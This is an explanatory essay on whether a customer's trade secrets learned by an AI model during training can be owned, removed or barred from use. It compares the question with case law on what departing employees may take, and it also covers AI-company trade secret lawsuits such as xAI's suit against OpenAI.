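# Whether knowledge absorbed into model weights can be owned, returned or forbidden

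## How knowledge enters model weights, and what the law protects

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another, and together they determine what the model outputs. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs become useful, and developers usually freeze them before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

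Trade secret law protects valuable information that a business keeps secret. It developed around documents, which a court can order someone to return, and employees' memories, which a court cannot erase. Model weights are neither documents nor memories, but numbers set during training. When a software supplier trains a model on a customer's confidential files, the files help set those numbers. The weights stay useful after the supplier deletes the files, and nobody can read them like a document.

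Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, an article on a technology-law blog, describes a manufacturer that gives an AI supplier twenty years of equipment-failure records, along with quality reports, operating manuals and troubleshooting playbooks. The supplier removes employee names, customer identifiers and serial numbers, then uses the rest to improve its model. To extend Brown's example, suppose the manufacturer then changes supplier. The old supplier returns the records and deletes its own copies, but it keeps using the model, which now predicts breakdowns better because of the training, to serve other factories, including some that compete with the manufacturer.

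Brown points out that a competitor would gain little from learning that one of the manufacturer's machines failed at 3:17 p.m. on a Tuesday, but might gain a great deal from learning that a particular mix of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to come three weeks before a failure. Brown calls the movement of this second kind of knowledge into a shared product a "knowledge leak", because competitors can benefit from it without seeing a file.

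Patterns like these are worth money. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Models that kept learning as new configurations arrived reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with a broad set of alternatives. Bosch was learning from its own machines, so the study involves no supplier or dispute, but it gives an idea of what a supplier in the manufacturer's case would be reluctant to give up.

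### Where a system keeps what it learned

Whether the old supplier can give anything up depends on where the learning went, and that takes a little mathematics. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together. For each batch of examples, the training program measures the model's error $L$, works out for every weight which direction would reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly that way:

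$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size and $\nabla L$ is the list of directions. Training on a maintenance record from 2009 changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and training on the next record changes the same weights again. Each fact ends up spread over many weights that also help store other facts, so the 2009 record has no specific location in the file.

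Even if the supplier had logged every training step and subtracted the weight changes that came from the manufacturer's records, the result would still be wrong. The program calculated each later step from weights that the records had already shifted, so those steps would also have been different without the records. The sure way to get the model that would have existed without the records is to train it again without them.

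A deployed system can hold what it learned in four places, and this problem does not affect them equally.

The *base weights* are the general model that all customers share. Anyone who controls the file can delete it, along with what every source contributed, but no one can take out only one customer's part.

A *fine-tuned copy* is a copy of an existing model that a developer has trained further on a smaller, more specific set of data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor, a company that makes AI software for programmers, built its model Composer 2.5 this way, by taking the openly published weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, and continuing the training on a large body of code. A supplier that makes a separate copy for each customer can delete one copy and still have the original. If it trains a single copy on ten customers' data, their data is mixed together as it is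 in the base weights, and deleting the copy for one customer also discards the training for the other nine.

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that the developer attaches to an unchanged base model and can remove by deleting the adapter's file. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and says it is about the size of a short phone video. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the same arrangement, in which new knowledge goes into the attached module and the original weights stay unchanged.

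*External memory* consists of notes, documents or database entries stored outside the weights, which software supplies to the model when it needs them. According to Transformer, Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, seems to remember its users because it stores chat information in a separate database. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories for business customers that are stored as files. Developers can export them, roll them back to an earlier version or redact them, and a log records which session each memory came from.

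*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that run for long periods, describes a trade-off between storing knowledge in weights and storing it in notes. Knowledge in weights is quick to consult but hard to edit reliably or audit. Notes take more work each time the system consults them, but people can inspect them and, in principle, undo them. The qualification is needed because deleting a note does not change a model already trained on it.

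The old supplier can fairly easily give up the manufacturer's failure patterns if it kept them in notes or in an adapter made only for this customer. But if it trained them into the base weights, it can delete them only by deleting its whole product.

### Continual learning, and what products did in 2026

Most training happens before release. Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly afterwards, from new data or from the work it is doing. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, set out the classical version of the problem. Tasks arrive one after another. At step $k$ the developer trains on the data for task $k$, with little or no access to the data for earlier tasks, and tries to keep the total expected error on all tasks so far low:

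$$\sum_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}[\mathcal{L}_i]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the data for task $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the error on it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Updates that help with the new task disturb the weights that the old tasks relied on, and performance on the old ones can collapse.

A manufacturer can't count on a model to forget the manufacturer's secrets on its own. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that part of the measured forgetting is "spurious": the model stops performing the old task, but the knowledge is still there and can be recovered. Developers also work hard to prevent forgetting because it damages their products.

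Feuerriegel notes that high-volume factories often cannot keep all their sensor data because the machines produce too much of it. A supplier may therefore truthfully say that it no longer holds any of the manufacturer's records, while its model still makes predictions that depend on them.

As of December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law professor's essay on regulation. The improvements that spread in 2026 were mostly in note-keeping. In May Anthropic announced "dreaming", in which its agents go back over recent work and store the memories worth keeping (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). The company discussed the technique again in November in *The components of agent memory* (2026). Its definition of agent memory in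 that article excludes changes to weights, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from Engram, a company that works on AI memory, calls text memory the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge.

Notes can help AI agents a lot. The Japanese company Rakuten credits Anthropic's memory feature with a 97% drop in its agents' first-pass errors, though that figure appears in Anthropic's own announcement.

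Cursor goes further and changes the weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. In one comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. For its code-completion model, Tab, Cursor reported needing only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next. It is hard to tell from the paper's description how much of any one customer's know-how enters the weights. The rewards are for the model's own suggestions, but the model made those suggestions while working on customers' code. Cursor is also exploring versions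 of Composer for particular organisations, which would bring its product closer to the manufacturer's case.

Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports a similar development in factory software, a feature from the company MVTec that lets its deep-learning software adapt as production environments change.

Engram's experiment mixes the two approaches. The company gave models a fixed set of notes about a workspace and trained them, using adapters, to use the notes well. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points. A model trained once still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, and Engram concluded that the training had taught general strategies rather than the notes' contents. This gives only limited support to a supplier who claims that its model learned skills and no secrets, because a model can cope with changed notes and still have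 absorbed some of what the old ones said.

### What counts as a trade secret, and as misusing one

United States Code (2021), *§1839. Definitions*, contains the federal definition of a trade secret and the definition of misappropriation added by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. In practice, those others are mostly competitors. The definition covers information "whether tangible or intangible, and whether or how stored", so on a plain reading, storing a failure pattern in model weights instead of a binder does not by itself stop it from being a secret.

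The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets nearly the same test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under article 2, information can count as secret "as a body" even where people in the trade know the separate pieces. That helps the manufacturer, since any single entry in its failure log may be commonplace.

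Under the US definition, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone got it by improper means such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. A person also misappropriates a secret by disclosing or using it without consent, if they obtained it improperly, or knew or had reason to know that it came with a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. Article 4 of the Directive likewise makes it unlawful to use a secret in breach of "a contractual or any other duty to limit the use". Both laws also apply to later recipients who knew, or should have known, that the secret reached them through someone else's wrongdoing.

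The old supplier stole nothing, because the manufacturer gave it the records. The case against it has to rest on its use of the records and on a duty that limited that use. The American definitions do not define "use", so a court would have to decide whether a company uses a secret when its model gives better warnings for reasons that no one at the company can explain. The Directive helps the manufacturer a little more. It defines "infringing goods" as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing significantly benefits from a secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed, so the goods need not contain a copy of the secret. It is less clear whether a model running on the supplier's servers would count as "goods".

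Protection is also easy to lose. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, contrasts it with a patent, which gives its holder a twenty-year monopoly. Anyone may discover a trade secret independently, or by taking a product apart, and then hold it on equal terms. Once the information becomes generally known, protection ends for everybody. A supplier whose model passes the manufacturer's early-warning pattern to the whole industry may therefore destroy the secret as well as exploit it. A rival that finds the same pattern in its own records has done nothing wrong. The Directive also expressly leaves employees free to take ordinary skill and experience to a new job.

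Copyright and data protection law also often come up in these disputes. Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, images or code that an author produced. It would protect the text of the manufacturer's troubleshooting playbook, but not the fact that a certain vibration precedes a breakdown. Data protection law gives a technician named in a repair log rights over that personal information, including a right to have it erased in some circumstances. The supplier in Brown's example addressed this concern by removing the names, but the failure patterns remained intact. Brown therefore argues that anonymisation can remove identity without removing competitive value.

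### Three questions about the old supplier's model

The manufacturer can put three separate demands to its old supplier, and a good answer to one may be no answer to another.

The manufacturer can claim that it owns what the model learned. American law does refer to the "owner" of a trade secret, but the Directive refers only to a "holder", someone who lawfully controls the secret. Under its preamble, the rules should not create any exclusive right to the information. Even if its claim to the secret succeeded, the manufacturer would not obviously own the weights, because other customers' data and the supplier's work also shaped them.

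It can ask the supplier to return the learning or remove it. Returning or deleting files is routine, but with weights, whether either is possible depends on which of the four places the supplier chose long before anyone thought about leaving.

Or it can ask that the supplier stop using what the model learned, for instance by not offering it to competitors. Such a ban does not require anyone to find the secret in the weights and remove it, but it does require a duty that covers learning as well as documents. Brown observes that many contractual safeguards cover who may possess, disclose or retain information, but not what a system may learn from it. A supplier that promised only to return the records and delete its copies can keep that promise and still use what the model learned.

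## What departing employees may take with them

Employers faced the manufacturer's problem long before anyone trained a model. Suppose a maintenance engineer at the factory, rather than a supplier's software, had learned the pattern that appears three weeks before a breakdown. She resigns, returns her laptop, copies nothing and joins a rival. She still knows the pattern, as well as how to read a vibration chart, which sensors to distrust and how to persuade a reluctant plant manager to stop a line. She may use some of this knowledge for her new employer, but not all of it. Judges have spent more than a century working out which parts she may use, one dispute at a time, so the rule is easiest to see in the cases.

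### Know-how and secrets

SI Handling Systems, a Pennsylvania company, sold a conveyor named CARTRAC. Its cars ran along a pair of rails, and a wheel under each car pressed against a long spinning tube between the rails. The car stood still when the wheel was square to the track and sped up as the wheel pivoted, reaching its top speed at 45 degrees. SI never claimed these principles as secrets, but it had spent years adapting the system for automobile factories, and in January 1981 General Motors ordered eight systems for more than $17 million.

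In April 1982 SI fired Richard Dentner, the executive who had led that work. Within weeks he was planning a competing product, ROBOTRAC, with Heico, a company founded by a former SI president. In a letter to a possible partner he stressed the need to "get the basic designs completed while they are still fresh in our minds". Three of SI's engineers joined Heico in February 1983. SI sued, and the trial judge barred the three engineers from designing, making or selling any car-on-track system until the full trial, except for one installation already under way.

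Heico and the former employees appealed. In the Third Circuit's *SI Handling Systems, Inc. v. Heisley* (1985), the appeal judges went through the fifteen things that the trial judge had treated as SI's secrets. They upheld eight and rejected seven. The main ones were these:

| What SI claimed | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its method of checking that drive tubes spin true | Secret | SI's own competent engineers had taken years to start using it |
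| Dimensions and tolerances of the plugs in the tubes | Secret | A competitor could not learn them by taking a system apart |
| The safety margin in its friction figure | Secret | Measurements of a working system would not reveal it |
| A Japanese partner's book of design formulas | Secret | Some formulas rested on unpublished experimental data |
| The cost and profit figures behind its prices | Secret | Outsiders could not readily get them, and ROBOTRAC's forecasts used them |
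| Which supplier sold bearings more cheaply | Not a secret | The supplier had every right to tell other customers |
| Who made the decisions at General Motors | Not a secret | General Motors was spreading this information itself |
| "Know-how" in systems engineering | Not a secret | It consisted of the employees' own ability and experience |

SI had paid for the work behind most of these, so investment alone cannot explain which ones it could protect. It lost on several because someone outside the company was free to pass on the facts, but it lost on know-how for a different reason. The trial judge had described know-how as knowledge of how to make a system work, which SI had gained through trial and error at its own expense, and had concluded that it belonged to SI. The appeal judges thought it was, in substance, an ability to solve new problems and enough experience to avoid old mistakes,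 and they let the engineers keep both.

SI could protect what the engineers' ability had already produced, once someone had compiled it for repeated use as a test procedure, a set of efficiency factors or a formula, but not the ability itself or anything they might later produce with it. The judges, quoting an earlier case, observed that otherwise an apprentice who rose to master workman could never go into business for himself, an arrangement they called "quasi-serfdom".

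The engineers had also devised a cheaper system for queuing cars while SI employed them, but had kept it from SI. The judges could not see how information that SI had never received could be its trade secret, though SI might sue for breach of the employment contracts.

A formula in a book is easy to tell from an engineer's talent, but most knowledge falls somewhere between the two. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Judge Adams wrote that in high-technology industries a worker's skill and the employer's competitive advantage were increasingly hard to separate. The 2026 lawsuits between AI companies have revived this problem. Adams wanted any court order to define the boundary precisely, because an employee willing to respect a former employer's secrets may have no way of knowing what they are.

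Knowledge of failures, which lawyers call negative know-how, is one of these middle cases. The appeal judges doubted that Pennsylvania employers could stop former staff from using it, but courts elsewhere have gone further in the employer's favour. In California, secret knowledge of what does not work is generally protectable, though courts and litigants have found it hard to identify in practice, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting "What Not to Do" as a Negative Trade Secret*. The litigator Maxwell Pritt notes that the federal judge William Alsup limited this protection by leaving engineers free to use practical insights that become part of their general skills. Pritt also asks whether a court can really make someone repeat a mistake in the next job. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) reports that courts throw out vague claims of this kind. An employer that identifies its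 failed experiments precisely may recover "head start damages" for the research its rival was able to skip.

The judges sent the ban on the three engineers back for redrafting. They objected to its prohibition on "concepting" a car-on-track system because they disliked the word and because no court could enforce a ban on having ideas. They also rejected SI's suggestion that the engineers should have to retrace every step of CARTRAC's development before selling anything similar. They wrote that a person who knows Los Angeles is west of Chicago should not have to look at a map before going there. They preferred a "lead time" injunction, which lasts only as long as honest independent development would have taken.

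### Fifty clients in one man's memory

All eight items were protected whether or not the engineers had taken them on paper. Judges have disagreed over whether that should matter, and an insurance dispute in Seattle raised the question directly.

Darwin Rieck, Jerry Kiser and Michael Rucker sold insurance for the Ed Nowogroski agency. In 1993, after failing to agree with the owner on a price for the business they handled, they left for a rival agency and solicited their old clients. Rieck testified that he knew his fifty largest clients well enough not to need a list, so the trial judge awarded nothing for those fifty and valued his other clients at $5,969.50. Kiser, who had done essentially the same thing, owed $73,306.

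In *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington held that the law protects a trade secret whether an employee takes it on paper or in memory. Washington, like most states, had adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute. Its definition of a secret, like the federal one, does not require a written record, and two of its examples, "method" and "technique", can exist without one. Rieck, a former employee, relied on an older "memory rule" that let former agents use customer names they remembered. An influential 1958 summary of American agency law had endorsed the rule, but the court declined to adopt it. The court quoted a treatise that criticised the rule for rewarding a good memory and penalising a forgetful one, and observed that a secret formula remains secret when an employee memorises it.

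The ruling is narrower than it may look, because nobody on appeal disputed that the client list, with its expiry dates and coverage details, was a trade secret. The judges therefore never had to separate the list from a salesman's familiarity with the people he had served for years. They repeated that Rieck could compete and use his general knowledge, skills and experience. They also acknowledged that other states disagreed, including Georgia, which did not protect customer information that an employee merely remembered. *Can't Get It out of My Head* (Murphy, 2023) still describes the law on remembered information as uncertain. Companies can also restore something like the memory rule between themselves by signing a residuals clause, which lets a recipient of confidential information use whatever its staff remember unaided.

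### The English classes

English judges reached the opposite result on similar facts. Barry Fowler was sales manager at Faccenda Chicken and developed its trade in fresh chickens, which salesmen sold from refrigerated vans on fixed routes. Quimbee's *Faccenda Chicken Ltd. v. Fowler* recounts that he lost his job after he was charged with stealing chickens, and that a court acquitted him. He then set up his own chicken business and hired eight of Faccenda's employees. Between them they knew the customers' names and addresses, their usual orders, the best routes, the delivery times and the prices.

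*Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, a summary of Mr Justice Goulding's trial judgment, describes the three classes into which he sorted what an employee knows. An employee may use trivial or publicly available information at any time. Specific trade secrets remain off limits even after he leaves, even if he knows them by heart. The third class is confidential information that he must keep to himself while employed but that inevitably stays in his head and becomes part of his own skill. He may use this information once he leaves, and Goulding put the sales information in this class.

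The Court of Appeal upheld the result in a judgment reported in 1986. It held that a former employee who has signed no special promise owes silence only on trade secrets and on information confidential enough to need the same protection. To decide what qualifies, the judges looked at four things:

- the nature of the job, since someone who regularly handles confidential material should expect stricter duties;
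- the nature of the information;
- whether the employer had impressed on the employee that it was confidential;
- whether, as *Nature of Confidentiality in Information* summarises the point, anyone could easily isolate it from information that the employee was free to use.

Each of these factors weighed against Faccenda. Van drivers and secretaries knew the sales information, the company had given no instruction to keep it secret, and the salesmen had needed to learn it to do their work. The prices might have been sensitive on their own, but the salesmen had learned them together with routes and orders that were clearly not secret. Fowler and his colleagues were therefore free to use what they knew of Faccenda's customers and pricing, according to Brightmine's *Employment law cases*.

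The Seattle agency had the stronger case for reasons that have little to do with memory. It had paid several hundred thousand dollars for books of clients, its manual and employment agreements told staff that client information was secret, and Rieck admitted knowing this. But the law also differs in principle. Washington protects a trade secret even when a departing employee has it only in memory, whereas England lets former employees use some information they had to keep confidential at work, because they cannot help remembering it.

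That freedom covers only what the employee actually remembers. In the passage from the judgment that *Roger Bullivant Ltd v Ellis* reproduces, a former employee may use such information "if and only to the extent that" he inevitably remembers it. Ellis, a managing director, had taken a card index of his employer's contacts. He would have remembered many of the names anyway, but because he had taken the cards, the court would not separate those names from the rest for his benefit.

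Mr Justice Laddie criticised the Faccenda classes in a later case about contact lenses. He rejected the idea that any information is so trivial that an employee may pass it to a competitor while still in the job, because doing so would breach the separate duty of loyalty. NIPC Law's *Confidential Information and Restraint of Trade* (2007) describes his reasoning as so clear that courts could be expected to drop the Faccenda scheme, and expresses some surprise that the Court of Appeal still used it in *Thomas v Farr* in 2007.

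### What an honest person would recognise

Even when information is sorted into classes, an employee needs a way to tell which class a given fact belongs to. Mr Justice Cross had proposed one twenty years before *Faccenda*, in *Printers & Finishers v Holloway* (1964). Holloway managed a factory that made flock-printed fabric by sticking short fibres to cloth in a pattern. He left to work for a competitor that was entering the same business. His old employer asked the court to stop him using the documents he had taken and what he remembered of its machinery and process.

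Cross banned the use of the documents. He said a court could also forbid the use of information that existed only in Holloway's head, if it formed a separate part of his stock of knowledge that a man of ordinary honesty and intelligence would recognise as his old employer's property. But Holloway's recollections of particular features of the plant were not readily separable from his general knowledge of flock printing and his skill in running such a plant. Cross thought an ordinary honest man would see nothing improper in putting those recollections at his new employer's disposal. He added that an employer who feared this kind of loss should ask staff for a covenant limiting where they could work afterwards.

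Cross's test depends on whether the information can be separated from the rest of what the person knows, and on whether the person would feel bound in conscience not to use it. Information can meet the first condition without meeting the second. A chemist may find a formula easy to isolate but have no idea that the company regards it as private, because everyone on the shop floor uses it. Cross wanted a test that employees could apply without a lawyer, and he warned that the law would defeat its own object if it enforced standards that ordinary people rejected.

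Sir Thomas Bingham later put the same contrast in terms of ownership in *Lancashire Fires Ltd v S A Lyons and Co Ltd*. He asked whether the former employee had used part of the old employer's "stock-in-trade" or his own professional expertise, even if he had gained it in the old job.

### The rule in written form

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized the American cases on the subject in its 1995 Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition. Section 42 makes employees and former employees liable if they use or disclose an employer's trade secret in breach of a duty of confidence. The official comments exempt general skill, knowledge, training and experience, even when they result directly from the employer's spending on the employee.

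The comments list considerations for a court to weigh in telling the two apart, but give no formula. Information peculiar to one employer's business is more likely to be a secret than information in wide use across an industry. The court can compare how much the employer and the employee each contributed to developing it. If competitors have tried to duplicate the information and failed, that suggests it is a secret. Taking a written list, or making a special effort to memorise one before resigning, is evidence that the information was valuable and hard to get elsewhere. The employer will ordinarily lose if the information is so closely bound up with the employee's whole working experience that protecting it would shut the employee out of jobs matching their general qualifications.

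Article 1(3) of the European Union's 2016 Directive takes a similar position. The Directive gives no ground for restricting employees' mobility, and in particular for limiting their use of information that is not a trade secret or of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". It also gives no ground for restrictions in employment contracts beyond those that EU or national law already allows. The word "honestly" serves partly the same purpose as Cross's man of ordinary honesty. An engineer who photographs the manufacturer's failure logs on her last weekend has not acquired them in the normal course of her job.

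### Why the law leaves people their skills

The classic statement of the reasons comes from *Wexler v. Greenberg*, a 1960 Pennsylvania case that *SI Handling* quotes at length. Greenberg, a chemist, had developed cleaning-product formulas for one company, and the court let him go on using them after he moved to another. The court acknowledged that without protection, a business could not afford to pay for research that a competitor could get by hiring away the staff. Large firms also have to trust employees with confidential information, and they will trust them with less if they may lose a secret whenever someone leaves.

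They weigh this against the worker's livelihood. An employee whom a former employer can restrain has less freedom to choose a job and less power to bargain over pay. The court found it paradoxical that the restraint falls hardest on people who have become experts and keeps them out of the industry where they are most productive. It also considered the harm to everyone else, because competition weakens when ideas, processes and methods stop moving between firms.

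Judge Adams built on this in *SI Handling*, writing that employee mobility lets skill and information go where they are most useful, which benefits consumers. He thought Pennsylvania courts had tended to favour employees for this reason, and he warned against letting precedents from before the growth of high-technology industries shift the balance back towards employers.

Informal exchange may matter even more in some fields. *Spill Your Trade Secrets*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, deals with science-based industries where innovation is fast and no single firm has all the knowledge it needs. Innovation in these industries is likely to be faster when inventors at different firms share know-how informally, and the article concludes that rights strong enough to let managers control such conversations would be bad policy. The claim covers only these industries, so it would do little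 to help an employee such as a chicken salesman.

Livelihood and mobility are the employee's own interests, while the spread of knowledge benefits competitors and customers no matter who spreads it. Only the second interest obviously applies when the learner is a model, because a model has no career to protect.

### When knowing is treated as using

Employers ordinarily sue because a former employee has used a secret or is about to. In a more ambitious argument, known as inevitable disclosure, the employer claims that the new job makes using the secret unavoidable, whatever the employee intends. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, publishes the full decision.

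William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which had revenues of more than $500 million a year, and had signed a confidentiality agreement. He knew the company's three-year strategic plan, its 1995 operating plan, its pricing plans for particular markets, and where it planned to spend extra money attacking rivals. On November 8, 1994, he accepted a senior job at Quaker Oats, which made Gatorade and was buying Snapple, but then told his superiors at PepsiCo that he only had an offer and was leaning "60/40" towards taking it. PepsiCo sued within days.

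The trial judge at first thought PepsiCo's fears speculative. After a hearing he changed his mind, barred Redmond from starting at Quaker until the end of May 1995, and permanently barred him from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld both orders.

The court accepted that the case was unusual, since nobody accused Quaker of wanting PepsiCo's recipe or its list of distributors. The danger was that Redmond would know PepsiCo's plans for 1995 while helping to set prices and promotions for Gatorade. The judges thought he could avoid relying on that knowledge only if he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". They compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player had joined the opposing team, playbook in hand, before the big game. They distinguished the plans from general skills, such as the ability to run a sales force, which Redmond was free to take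 to Quaker.

The decision is limited in two ways. The appeal judges kept an earlier ruling that taking a similar job at a competitor does not by itself make disclosure inevitable, and they relied on Redmond's conduct. The trial judge had found that he told "out and out lies", and that his own word would be the only practical check on whether he was using PepsiCo's secrets. The appeal judges admitted that the facts could support a kinder reading, such as an attempt to gain leverage in pay negotiations, but deferred to the judge who had heard the witnesses. An employee with the same knowledge and a better record for honesty might well have won.

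A California court heard a very similar case seven years later and refused to follow the Chicago ruling. Douglas Whyte was a vice-president of the lock maker Schlage, responsible for sales to The Home Depot, which bought 38 percent of what Schlage sold, according to Proskauer's *FLIR Sys., Inc. v. Parrish*. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no promise not to compete. WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law* recounts that he took a similar job at a rival, Kwikset, and attended key meetings at Schlage after accepting it. A court could therefore have doubted his candour much as the Chicago judges doubted Redmond's.

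In *Schlage Lock Company v. Whyte* (2002), the California Court of Appeal agreed that some of what Whyte knew could be a trade secret but still let him work. FindLaw identifies the case as the first published California decision to reject inevitable disclosure. Mondaq's *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets* traces that rejection to section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which voids most agreements not to compete. The judges reasoned that an order based on inferred disclosure restrains employment as well as the use of secrets. It would give Schlage, after the fact, a non-compete agreement that Whyte had never signed and that California would not have enforced if he had.

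The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 takes a middle course. A federal court may forbid actual or threatened misappropriation, but it may not bar a person from taking a job. It may set conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows. Its order also may not conflict with a state law that prohibits restraints on lawful work, which preserves California's position. Redmond's lies might count as evidence of a threat, but his knowledge of the 1995 plan would not be enough. The Act leaves state trade secret law in place, though, so an employer in Illinois can still cite *PepsiCo* in a claim under that state's statute.

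### Secret and still free to use

Almost every judge in these cases affirmed that general skill and knowledge belong to the employee. The law professor Camilla Hrdy shows in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019) that this principle is hard to apply. She starts from two rules that conflict. Employers may share secrets with their staff without losing protection if they take reasonable precautions. But information loses protection if it becomes part of an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, which can easily happen when employees use it every day.

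Courts in all fifty states recognise the exclusion, Hrdy writes, but no legislature has codified it, and courts often apply a weaker test in its place. They treat information as a secret if people outside the company do not generally know it and the employee did not know it before taking the job. This test fails to exclude information that is secret but that the employee needs to keep working in the profession. Hrdy argues that the exclusion originally existed to protect employees' use of such information. As a result of the omission, people can lose a new job even if they never agreed not to compete.

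The leading cases partly support her. In the know-how ruling in *SI Handling*, the judges took the separate step she asks for. They accepted that the engineers' experience was valuable to SI and had cost it money, but still let the engineers keep it. Elsewhere in the judgment, they mostly asked who outside SI knew the information or could find it out. That step did not come up in *Nowogroski*, because nobody disputed that the list was secret. The EU's Directive fits her reading better than the American statutes do, because article 1(3) mentions skills and experience separately from information that is not a trade secret. That leaves room for something to be secret and still go with the employee.

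Taken to its limit, though, her category would include much of what employers now protect. Rieck used his client information every day, and little of what he knew was more closely tied to his work. If daily use turned a secret into skill, the most trusted employees would be the freest to take secrets with them, and employers would respond as *Wexler* predicted, by telling them less. The Restatement avoids this by applying a different test, which is whether protection would shut the employee out of suitable work altogether. Rieck could have gone on selling insurance to other people, but an engineer barred from using their knowledge of how to design a car-on-track conveyor would have had more trouble finding suitable work.

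### Questions to put to any learner

The questions courts ask in these cases do not depend on the learner being a person. The first is whether the information is secret, because a learner may use information that is not secret, whatever the other answers are. Evidence of use matters more to whether a court will intervene than to who is entitled to the knowledge. Judges weigh the remaining questions together, and none is decisive alone. A memorised secret can remain a secret, so where the learner stores the information is not one of the questions. English law is, however, more lenient about what an employee cannot help remembering.

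1. Is the information secret? It is not if the trade knows it, if a competitor could work it out from the product, or if an outsider is free to pass it on.
2. Is it particular to this source? The maintenance engineer would have learned to read a vibration chart at any factory, but she could have learned the quirks of one company's machines only there.
3. Can someone state it separately from the learner's general ability, as a figure, formula, list or plan?
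4. Would an honest person in the learner's position have recognised it as the source's property, given what it was and what the source had said about it?
5. Who contributed more to producing it, the source or the learner?
6. If a court banned its use, could the learner still do the work for which it is generally qualified?
7. Does any evidence show that the learner has used the information or is about to, such as copied files, deliberate memorising or lies, beyond the fact that the learner knows it?

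## Lawsuits over machine-learning know-how: proving that a secret was used

AI companies have increasingly sued over trade secrets they say their engineers took to rivals. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other intellectual property protection for AI technology.

None of the leading suits involves a supplier that trained a model on a customer's records, so none settles the manufacturer's dispute with its old supplier. But the plaintiffs had to say precisely what the secret was and show that the rival had obtained or used it, and the manufacturer would have to do the same. Most of the plaintiffs struggled with at least one of these requirements.

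### xAI's engineers and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, after a run of departures that summer in which, it said, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the litigator Sarah Tishler, follows the case. xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to his own device before joining OpenAI. The secrets it claimed included Grok's architecture and training processes, the design of its computing clusters and its methods for building data centres.

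OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss*, filed that October, argued that, whatever the engineers had done, xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever acquired, used or knew about the secrets. OpenAI also said that Fraiture had deleted the material before he started work.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would plausibly add up to a violation. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin decided that xAI's allegations against OpenAI did not. xAI had alleged that several employees left at about the same time, talked to the same OpenAI recruiter over the encrypted app Signal, and downloaded xAI's files while negotiating their new jobs. Lin did not think this was enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged the theft. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's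 *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

The result fits California's approach in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.*, where the court refused to treat knowing a secret as using it. Beck Reed Riden also cites a 2010 California decision, *Silvaco v. Intel*, which held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. An employer in a state that accepts inevitable disclosure might have had more success on the same facts, at least against the engineers.

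An early victory also hurt xAI's case. xAI had obtained a temporary order barring Li from any role at OpenAI until it could confirm that he no longer held its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Since Li never started work there, xAI had little basis for claiming that OpenAI had used his files.

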